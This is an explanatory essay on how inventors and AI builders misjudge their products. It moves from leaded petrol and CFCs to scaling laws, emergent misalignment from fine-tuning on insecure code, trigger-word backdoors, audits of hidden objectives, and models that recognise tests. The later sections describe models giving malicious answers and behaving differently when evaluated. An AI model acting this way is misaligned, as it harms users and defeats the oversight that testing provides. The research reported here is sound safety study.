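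Edison also judged his own forecasts generously. In *The Perfected Phonograph*, published in June 1888, he wrote that the predictions he had made ten years earlier "are now verified". His reason was that the improved machine would be in the public's hands by the time readers saw the article.

### The laser

Some of the people trying to build a laser had written down uses for it before one existed. People still overlook this when they repeat a joke by Irnee D'Haenens, who called the laser "a solution looking for a problem" soon after he helped Theodore Maiman build the first one in 1960. Bromberg (1988), in *The Birth of the Laser*, describes a notebook in which Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia University, listed possible uses in November 1957, including chemistry, radar, communication and precise measurement. He was most excited by the idea of focusing the beam on a tiny target,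 which might get hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got more energy out of a fusion target than its lasers had delivered to it.

At his press conference in July 1960, Maiman named five uses for the laser. *Laser Evolution* (Hecht, 2009) lists them as amplifying light, probing the nature of matter, communicating in space, adding communications channels, and concentrating light for chemistry, industry and medicine. Lasers now do all of these things, and Hecht says the choices "seem prophetic". But the list was very broad and had no dates. It is hard to think of a result that would have proved "probing the nature of matter" wrong.

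The details were much harder to predict. In 1960, engineers imagined sending laser signals through the air, and scientists at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, fired pulses at a tower 25 miles away. When open air proved unreliable, Bell tried hollow pipes with heaters that made the air inside act as a lens. The extra channels that Maiman had correctly predicted depended on the work of another company, the Corning Glass Works, which in 1970 produced the first fibre that carried light without losing much of it. According to Rosenberg, the best transatlantic telephone cable could carry 138 conversations at once in 1966, and the first fibre-optic one carried 40,000 in 1988.

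Hecht adds that nobody anticipated the variety of medical treatments that would use lasers. Charles Townes, who had helped work out the theory of the laser, at first expected few applications, but lasers later saved the sight of some of his friends. However, lasers have not met early expectations for clearing blocked arteries.

Bell's staff disagreed about the laser's value for communications. Its patent lawyers at first refused to patent the idea because light had never mattered to communications. But in 1958 Rudolf Kompfner, who ran a research section at Bell Labs, thought that optical communication was probably the next step. A government that asked Bell about lasers that year would have got a different answer depending on who replied.

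The verdict on these forecasts also depends on when someone judges them, and anyone judging the 1960 forecasts would have been much harsher after seven years than after thirty. In *Laser applications*, Maiman (1967) called the publicity about commercial and industrial uses somewhat misleading and stressed the laser's value to science. Smithsonian Magazine's *Today We Use Lasers For Almost Everything* (2017) quotes a 1981 *New York Times* article that found the laser "finally, very slowly but surely" living up to its billing.

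### Leaded petrol

Edison and the laser's inventors mostly misjudged the benefits of their inventions. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, was responsible for two of the best-known harms from new technology. In December 1921 he found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when some of the fuel explodes at the wrong moment.

Doctors had known for centuries that lead is poisonous. In October 1922, before leaded gasoline went on sale, William Mansfield Clark, a chemist at the US Public Health Service, warned that lead from exhausts would collect along busy roads. When the Surgeon General wrote to ask about the danger, Thomas Midgley, the fuel's inventor, replied that the makers had given it serious thought, although nobody had done any experiments, and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. David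 Rosner and Gerald Markowitz describe this exchange in *A "Gift of God"?* (1985).

In October 1924, five workers died after making the additive at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with violent hallucinations. Midgley, who had already had lead poisoning, rubbed the liquid on his hands in front of reporters and breathed in its vapour. The companies argued, fairly, that the poisoning of workers by a concentrated liquid was weak evidence about the thin exhaust that reached the public. But Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, was more worried about the exhaust than about the factories. In 1925 he predicted that the poisoning would come on so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public and the government noticed.

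A committee appointed by the Surgeon General studied 252 men, including drivers and garage workers. In 1926 it reported no good grounds for banning leaded petrol, but it warned that longer and wider use might change that conclusion and asked for more research. For decades, the industry paid for most of that research. Between 1976 and 1980, refiners cut the amount of lead in American petrol, and *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels* (1983) reported that the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by about 37 per cent over the same period. Later studies found that even fairly low levels reduce children's intelligence. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

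Clark and Henderson could not prove their case in the 1920s, because nobody had measured what small doses do to a population over many years. But they correctly described how the lead would reach people, and Henderson explained why the authorities would be slow to react. Midgley made a forecast that someone could have checked by measuring dust in city streets. He had a product to sell and no data, so the immediate interest Merton described explains his confidence better than ignorance does.

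### Chlorofluorocarbons

In 1928 Midgley's employer asked him for a safer refrigerant. Refrigerators then used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if they leaked. Midgley and his colleagues turned to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that are so stable that they don't burn and are hardly toxic. In 1930 he demonstrated one to the American Chemical Society by inhaling a lungful and blowing out a candle with it.

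He was right about both the dangers he had tested for. The harm came from the stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so over many years they drift up into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom, which reacts with ozone (O₃):

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

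Scientists in 1930 knew that the ozone layer existed, but nobody had proposed these reactions or could measure such thin traces of gas in the air. James Lovelock built a sensitive enough detector in the 1950s, and in the early 1970s he used it to find a CFC all over the Atlantic. Yet in 1973 he and his colleagues wrote that the presence of these compounds was "no conceivable hazard". Like Midgley, Lovelock did not know the relevant chemistry, though he had not invented CFCs and was not defending a product.

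In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper in *Nature* warning that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone. Manufacturers could no longer claim that nobody had thought of the harm. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but DuPont, the largest producer, did not agree to phase out CFCs until 1988, three years after British scientists had reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica. Midgley was unaware, in Schipper's sense, of the danger to ozone in 1930, whereas DuPont in 1980 had read about it and disputed the evidence.

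In 1924 and again in 1930, the same inventor breathed in his product in front of an audience to show that it was safe. A chemist and a physiologist could have told the 1924 audience what was wrong with his assurance about lead, but nobody in 1930 could have identified the problem with CFCs. An independent review with the power to demand street measurements might have caught the lead problem early, but it would still have approved CFCs.

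The warning about ozone is also an example of Merton's fifth cause. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. Newman and colleagues, in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), simulated a world in which production had kept growing and found that two thirds of the ozone layer would be gone by 2065. That won't happen now, because people believed the warning. Anyone who judged warnings only by whether the disaster happened would wrongly count this one as a mistake.

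### How often technology forecasts come true

A few researchers have scored old technology forecasts in bulk. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright examined 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely in the last third of the twentieth century. The list included pocket telephones, multiple applications of lasers, and artificial moons to light large areas at night. Judges decided which innovations had arrived by 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright thought the computing forecasts did well because they followed long trends of falling cost and rising performance. Kahn and Wiener were think tank analysts and had not built these technologies themselves.

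Fye and colleagues, in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), took forecasts from government documents and other published sources and tested nine attributes that might affect accuracy. Only two had a statistically significant effect. Forecasts were more accurate when they covered shorter periods and when they used quantitative methods, such as extending a trend. Expert opinion was best for predicting whether an event would happen, but worse for predicting when. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too late as too early. Forecasts about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest.

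Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti were more encouraging about long-range forecasts. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), they asked experts to assess predictions that writers on warfare made in the 1990s for around 2020. They rated the overall accuracy as quite high. Forecasts about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than forecasts about technologies with physical effects, such as weapons.

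In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was more cautious, concluding that he could learn little of value from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to judge. Forecasters had rarely given probabilities, so he couldn't check their calibration, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with. Albright's 80 per cent for computing, for example, may partly reflect trends that anyone could have extended.

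These studies don't measure how often makers' forecasts were right. They also mostly score predictions about whether a technology would exist or how well it would perform. Kahn and Wiener's prediction of pocket telephones could be scored as correct even if they didn't foresee how the phones would affect conversation at dinner. Nobody has produced a comparable score for forecasts of social effects, so there are only individual cases as evidence on the question that matters most to the public.

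### Hindsight and selection

Hindsight makes those cases look clearer than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked them to judge from it how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34 per cent. Those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Fischhoff told other groups that the war had ended differently, and they also gave a higher probability to the outcome they had been told. In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and the bias remained.

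A reader who knows what leaded petrol did will therefore tend to overrate how obvious the danger was in 1925. The best protection is to check what people wrote at the time. Clark's letter and Henderson's prediction are good evidence because both men wrote before anyone knew the result. Nobody has found a similar warning about CFCs and ozone from 1930, so it would be unfair to say that Midgley should have known.

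Studying only successful inventions can also make inventors seem worse at foresight than they were. Suppose 100 inventors each say that their device has a 5 per cent chance of transforming an industry, and five devices do. The inventors' estimates were perfectly calibrated, but a historian who studies only the five famous devices will find five inventors who thought success very unlikely, and may conclude that inventors lack imagination. Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal and that he deliberately chose many of the most important innovations of the twentieth century. This was reasonable for his purpose, but it means his examples over-represent inventions that did better than people expected.

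A list of failed products would suggest instead that people expect too much of new technologies. In his published reply to Rosenberg, the economic historian Joel Mokyr remarks that anyone can have fun collecting failed predictions. He notes that 70 per cent of new products that reach supermarket shelves are gone within a year, and presumably somebody expected each of them to sell. Mokyr also objects to Rosenberg's talk of a failure of imagination, because many people in the 1950s vividly imagined a future of routine space travel.

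Stories about harm have the same flaw. Henderson is famous because he was right about lead. To know how much weight a critic's warning deserved in 1925, one would also need to count the new products that did no harm, both those that critics warned about and those that no one did.

### From earlier inventors to AI builders

Edison could cover most of the phonograph's uses in a dozen headings, but a language model will attempt almost anything that people can put into words, so its builders will leave more uses off their list. AI is closer to steam, electricity and the computer, which also spread from one industry to the next and whose uses early observers badly misjudged. In this respect, Rosenberg's evidence applies more strongly to AI than to the average invention.

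A factory owner had to rebuild his plant to get the full benefit of electricity, whereas a software company can put a new model in front of millions of people within days. Builders therefore learn quickly which uses are popular, and they can correct a bad forecast far sooner than Edison could. But slow harms still take just as long to appear, so use can spread faster than the evidence of harm, as Henderson worried it would with lead. If the algebra tutor weakens pupils' ability to work alone, the effect may take years of schooling to show, and by then the company may have replaced the model several times.

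In the studies that scored technology forecasts, those about computing did better than those about almost anything else. This is a good reason to take AI builders' forecasts of capability seriously, particularly over a few years and where a measured trend supports them. It is not a reason to trust their claims about AI's effects, because the studies hardly tested claims of that kind.

With these corrections, the historical cases don't show that makers are usually wrong or that outsiders usually know better. They do suggest that builders' claims should be judged differently depending on what is being claimed. Builders who name a broad field in which a system will be useful may well be right, as Gould and Maiman were, but they deserve less trust on which uses will matter most and when they will arrive. When builders say that a product is harmless, it makes sense to ask for their measurements.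 Midgley had none for lead in the streets. He had good measurements showing that CFCs were safe to breathe and did not burn, but these did not cover effects on the stratosphere.

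## Why trained models surprise the people who train them

The builders of a language model have one very good measurement, the model's average error when it guesses the next piece of text. They can even predict this error before training. But they can't tell from it which tasks the model will be able to do, or how it will behave towards its users.

### The average error

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), written at Anthropic, describes this combination. The predictable part is a number called the loss. As a model reads a text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on the token that does come next is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to that token and ln is the natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of about 0.7, and 0.05 gives about 3. The loss, L, is the average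 of these errors over a large body of text.

Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss falls as models grow, according to the formula

L(N) = (N₀ / N)^α.

N is the number of weights, or parameters, in the model. N₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the results of models they have already trained. N₀ sets the overall level of the loss, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as N grows. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.076, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5 per cent if the model also gets enough text and computing power. Formulas of the same form relate the loss to each of those.

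The formula is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Ganguli and colleagues report that measured losses stay very close to such lines over several orders of magnitude. A company can therefore train a few small models cheaply, extend the line, and estimate the loss of a model that will cost millions before paying for it. Ganguli and colleagues expected this to make large models a safer investment and so encourage more companies to build them, even though nobody could say in detail what the models would do.

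The scaling laws of 2020 were wrong about how best to divide computing power between model size and training text. A few weeks after Ganguli's paper appeared, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that companies had been making their models too big for the amount of text they trained them on. DeepMind's Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, compared with 280 billion for its older Gopher. Chinchilla was trained with about the same computing power but on more than four times as much text, and it did better across a wide range of tests. As Amodei explained to the investor Anjney Midha in *Improving AI* (2023), the revised rule is that a company with n times as much computing power should use √n times as much data and make the model √n times as large. With 100 times the computing power, it should increase both tenfold. Builders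 had predicted the loss of the models they planned quite accurately, but they had missed that the same computing power could have produced a better model.

### Abilities hidden by the average

A model's average error can fall smoothly while its error on particular tasks does not. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and the error on those tokens falls from 3 in a small model to zero in a larger one. The larger model has learned to add, but this lowers its average error by only 0.00003, too little to notice on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

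"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" collects several examples of abilities that jump as models grow. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 per cent of three-digit additions right. The model with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. On an exam in many subjects where guessing would score 25 per cent, Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30 per cent, and the full-sized one scored 60 per cent. The paper reports an impression that such jumps happen on a minority of tasks but are not especially rare. However, OpenAI had trained no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the addition results can't show how sudden the rise was.

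A builder can also miss an ability because nobody has asked the model to use it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that they could get it to discuss anything with the right inputs.

Ganguli and colleagues tested their language models on a task that they think no such model should do. They gave the models short descriptions of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and asked which of them would re-offend within two years. The largest model was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial program that scores this risk. When the description mentioned race, the model wrongly predicted re-offending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Accuracy rose with model size, so tests of the smaller models could have shown the ability developing, but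 a company that sells a chatbot has no obvious reason to test whether it can predict re-offending.

In another experiment they measured how often their models produced rude or disrespectful text. The rate rose smoothly with model size, so builders could have forecast it by extending the trend from smaller models, but a builder who tracked only the loss would have expected larger models to be better in every way.

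Benefits can go unnoticed in the same way. In a smaller test, the same models worked as simple recommendation systems with hardly any data for the task, and the larger models did better. This surprised the researchers.

### What OpenAI and its users found in GPT-3

Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice-president of research when it trained GPT-3, told a conference that during the training the company found abilities it hadn't anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing code in Python. After the release, the company learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a company has to put a model in front of a million people to discover some of the things it can do, and he worried that he could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks and not know it. His remarks appear in *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, The Day's version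 of the Washington Post article *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023).

Amodei told this story more than two years after the event, but it fits the public record. In July 2020 a developer named Sharif Shameem posted a widely shared demonstration of GPT-3 turning plain descriptions into code for web pages.

By this account, the builders found two of the three abilities, and the one they missed was similar to one they already knew about. After seeing the Python, OpenAI could have asked which other programming languages were in the training data. So the story is better evidence that builders don't check everything than that users find abilities builders couldn't have guessed.

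Amodei told Midha that he was really surprised by how well a language model had learned Python. OpenAI had simply collected text from the web, and only between 0.1 and 1 per cent of it was Python. Searching the data would have revealed the code, but not how well a model could learn from so little of it. From this result, he predicted that a bigger model trained on far more code would do much better. Programming has since become one of the main uses of language models.

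### When a jump comes from the marking

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls such surprises emergent abilities. Smaller models lack them and larger models have them, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This unpredictability alarmed people who worried about dangerous abilities. Ganguli told Quanta Magazine in 2023 that researchers did not know how to tell where the capability for harm would arise smoothly and where unpredictably.

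Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the jumps often come from the scoring rule. Suppose the answer to a problem is ten tokens long, and the examiner gives a mark only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent of each other, its chance of a mark is

P = p¹⁰.

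If a test gives marks only when all ten tokens of an answer are correct, a model that has an independent 0.5 probability of getting each token right earns about 0.1 per cent of the marks. At a probability of 0.9 it earns about 35 per cent, and at 0.99 about 90 per cent. On a graph of marks, the ability seems to appear suddenly, although accuracy per token has been rising all along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only for the top choice in a multiple-choice question. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a rule that gave partial credit, the improvement was smooth.

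A builder can therefore forecast progress by tracking accuracy per token. The jump in marks is still real, because a customer who asks for a phone number needs every digit, and a program with one wrong character may not run. Small errors in forecasting accuracy per token also become large errors in forecasting how many whole answers will be right. If the builder expects 0.95 per token and the model reaches 0.99, she will have predicted 60 per cent of ten-token answers correct when the result is 90 per cent. She also has to know which task to track before the ability is useful, and the rescoring didn't help anyone with tasks they hadn't thought of.

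### How well builders can predict a particular ability

OpenAI showed in 2023 that such forecasts can work, when it used much smaller models to predict how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance on a task followed a predictable trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to the set-up, such as measuring the loss on different text, could change the trend completely.

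*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer and another group of colleagues, explains why multiple-choice scores are harder to forecast than they look. Suppose the model behind the algebra tutor gives the correct option a probability of 0.3. It gets the mark if every wrong option has a lower probability, but not if one of them has 0.4. To predict the score, the builder has to predict the probabilities of particular wrong answers, and the loss doesn't help her do that because it depends only on the probability of the right one.

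A builder can therefore forecast a particular ability fairly well if she has chosen the task in advance, has results from a series of smaller models, and sees a trend in those results. Without these, she can infer from the scaling law only that the next model will probably be better on average.

### Emergent misalignment

A model's behaviour is even harder to predict than its skills. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that models are "very unpredictable" and hard to make reliable. An experiment with insecure code produced a result much stranger than an unexpected skill.

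In the slides for their talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues call their finding "a coincidental discovery" from an earlier project on whether models can describe habits they have picked up in training. They had trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and when they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned a model, which means they trained a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for help with code, followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on similar requests.

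They then asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded the incoherent ones. About 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful in ways its builders would not want. The original GPT-4o gave none. One answer proposed that AI should enslave humans, and another suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. It is as if the company behind the algebra tutor had trained it on worked solutions containing mistakes, expecting it to become bad at algebra, and it had started advising pupils to poison themselves.

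The researchers tried several similar kinds of training to find out what caused this. Training on secure code didn't have the effect. Training a model to comply with harmful requests made it more obedient to bad users but not malicious towards ordinary ones. The most revealing comparison used the same insecure code, but in response to users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply, since someone who secretly puts flaws into a stranger's program probably means harm.

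The effect did not depend on code. The researchers asked a model to be "evil and misaligned" and continue sequences of numbers, and it often used numbers such as 666. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction, and it also gave misaligned answers, especially when the question was laid out like the training examples. Other researchers got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports, with misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time.

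Two of the results show why builders might not catch such problems early. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models and rose to about 50 per cent in GPT-4.1, the newest OpenAI model the researchers tried, so a trial run on a small, cheap model might have found nothing. The researchers also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the user's message, and a tester who never typed that word would have missed the problem.

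The 20 per cent figure applies to eight questions the researchers selected, and it isn't the rate a customer would see in ordinary use. Betley and colleagues say their tests may not predict how much harm a model would do in practice. But a rise from zero to 20 per cent on any set of ordinary questions is large, and nobody had intended it.

### Whether experts expected it

Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight suggest that researchers who already know about this result can't reliably say whether they would have predicted it. Owain Evans, who supervised the work, told 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, that Betley's team ran "a little survey" beforehand. They asked people to predict the result without telling them that it was surprising, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans also knew of no theory that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al.,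 2025), which reports follow-up experiments, describes the respondents as experts and says the survey showed that the result was highly unexpected.

Evans himself calls this a little survey, and it is too small to establish what share of specialists would have been wrong. His team also had a reason to run it only because they already had a strange result. Nobody surveys experts about the many fine-tuning runs that turn out as planned. The survey is decent evidence that people who know these systems well can miss a large effect, but it doesn't show how often they do.

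### How solid the effect is

The effect does not seem to come only from how one company trains its models. Betley and colleagues also found it in a base model, which had not been post-trained. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether changing the text about AI in models' pre-training data helps. All four of its models, including one that pre-training had made much better behaved, became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets.

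The size of the effect and how easily it can be reversed are much less certain. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to remove the misalignment, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected the model. But the researchers then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when they matched the lengths, the quick recovery and the later resistance largely disappeared. They had reproduced the misalignment, but a company that relied on the first version of their experiment would have thought it had a remedy.

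A misalignment rate of a few per cent may also mean little. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned on harmless material. Of the coherent answers, 5.9 per cent were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on scatological ones. An earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code had produced 4 per cent. The researchers conclude that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment. But the model trained on aesthetic preferences gave coherent answers only 918 times out of 1,200, so the training may have damaged the model rather than misaligned it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that common tests can mistake lost ability for changed behaviour, and that the rate depends on the judge, the cut-off and the questions. Two models with the same overall rate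 can also misbehave in different ways. These problems do not explain the 20 per cent rate in GPT-4o, which is several times higher and did not appear after matched training on secure code.

### Predicting it now

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect is predictable. When a model reads a text, each layer turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and texts that the model treats as similar get similar lists. Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues recorded its activations for the harmful training examples and for 822 prompts that people had typed to chatbots. They measured how far each prompt's activations were from the centre of those for the training examples. Then they fine-tuned the model and had another AI system score its answers for "evilness".

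The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the more evil the answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was close to zero. The effect of distance also helps explain why layout matters. Rewriting training examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

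Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation is weaker for any single prompt. They also reported the layer that worked best, although many other layers showed the pattern. Their measure ranks prompts but doesn't predict how badly the model will behave overall. And they published it in August 2026, about 18 months after the first paper on the effect, when researchers already knew what to look for. Someone calculating these distances in 2024 would not have thought to score the model's answers for malice unless she already suspected that training on insecure code could make it malicious.

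A builder can still use this today. Before she fine-tunes a model, she can calculate which kinds of prompt lie closest to her new data and test those first. Other researchers are trying to forecast the misbehaviour itself. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a system that uses the training data to predict whether a given model will develop a given kind of misbehaviour. The paper scores the predictions on 426 test cases, partly by the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

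### What builders learn by looking inside

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a network is doing from its weights and activations. In his essay on the subject, Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed to have methods by 2027 that could reliably detect most problems in a model.

One common method is to find a direction in the activations by averaging them when a model gives harmful answers, doing the same for harmless answers, and subtracting one average from the other. Pushing the activations along this direction makes the model behave worse, and removing it makes the model behave better. A second method is to train another network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Betley and colleagues report that an OpenAI team used this method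 on misaligned models and found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code had strengthened this feature, and it then became active on questions unrelated to code.

These methods let a builder test an explanation by changing the activations and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. But what she learns from one model may not apply to the next, and reusing a fix could make the next model worse. Li and colleagues compared the harmful directions in models that they had fine-tuned on different data, using a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar, at 0.77, while those for bad medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

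Earlier researchers had reported a warning sign, a sharp turn in the path of the weights during training at about the time a model becomes misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw this turn in the first round of training but not in the later rounds, so a builder can't treat its absence as a sign that the model's behaviour has stayed the same.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the steps by which a model produces a particular answer, and said their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a complete trace would explain only one prompt, and a builder can't trace millions of prompts. Inspection also requires a trained model. Li and colleagues could calculate their distances in advance because fine-tuning starts from a finished model, but a company deciding whether to pre-train a much larger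 one has no weights to inspect.

Interpretability is most useful when a builder already has a suspicion. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal with the help of sparse autoencoders and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and it failed. Builders therefore have an advantage over outsiders. But the teams knew there was something to find, while a company checking its next release does not know whether there is.

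## How well tests before release predict behaviour after it

A company can check a new model for a problem by running many test conversations and counting the failures. Even if it finds none, the model could still do a good deal of harm once millions of people use it, and it may behave differently with real users than it did in the tests.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose the company behind the algebra tutor runs 3,000 test conversations, and the tutor never gives a pupil dangerous advice. If the tutor fails with probability p in each conversation, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failure in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5 per cent:

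(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, the company would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures, so 3/n is a 95 per cent upper bound. For the tutor, the bound is one failure in 1,000 conversations. If pupils have 50,000 conversations with it on a school night, the tests haven't ruled out 50 failures that night.

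A company can also use the rule to work out how many tests it needs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that 100,000 samples give a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one case of a failure that happens 3 times in 100,000.

Now take a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. The chance that a million test conversations will show it at least once is

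1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 per cent. Nine times out of ten, the company would see nothing. A billion real conversations would then produce about 100 cases. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case before release, the company would need 30 million test conversations. A billion is not a fanciful number, since people send language models billions of queries a day, according to Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

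Testing each prompt only once can also hide failures, because a model picks its words partly at random, so its answers to the same prompt can differ. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests when it gave a single answer to each, always choosing the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74 per cent of the requests.

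### Why tests mislead

The rule of three assumes that test conversations are a random sample of real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) gives three reasons why this is usually false: tests cover too few situations, their prompts are unlike what most users type, and models can often tell that they are being tested.

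Testers write tests for the failures they have thought of, so they can miss others. A company that fine-tuned a model on insecure code would naturally test the code the model writes, and so would miss the malicious answers to ordinary questions that Betley and colleagues found.

Test prompts are unrepresentative partly by design, since a tester learns little from a prompt that every model handles well. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, for example, are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed sexual content in response to 6.7 per cent of the challenging prompts on that subject, but in only about 0.11 per cent of its replies to ordinary users. This gap matters because the two rates don't always rise and fall together. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both had a perfect score on the challenging prompts about extremism, but the rate of disallowed extremist content in real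 use was more than five times as high for GPT-5.4.

A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will pass the test and then misbehave with users. In one of several measurements with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations. It relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments, so a model used as an algebra tutor might mistake pupils' questions for a test.

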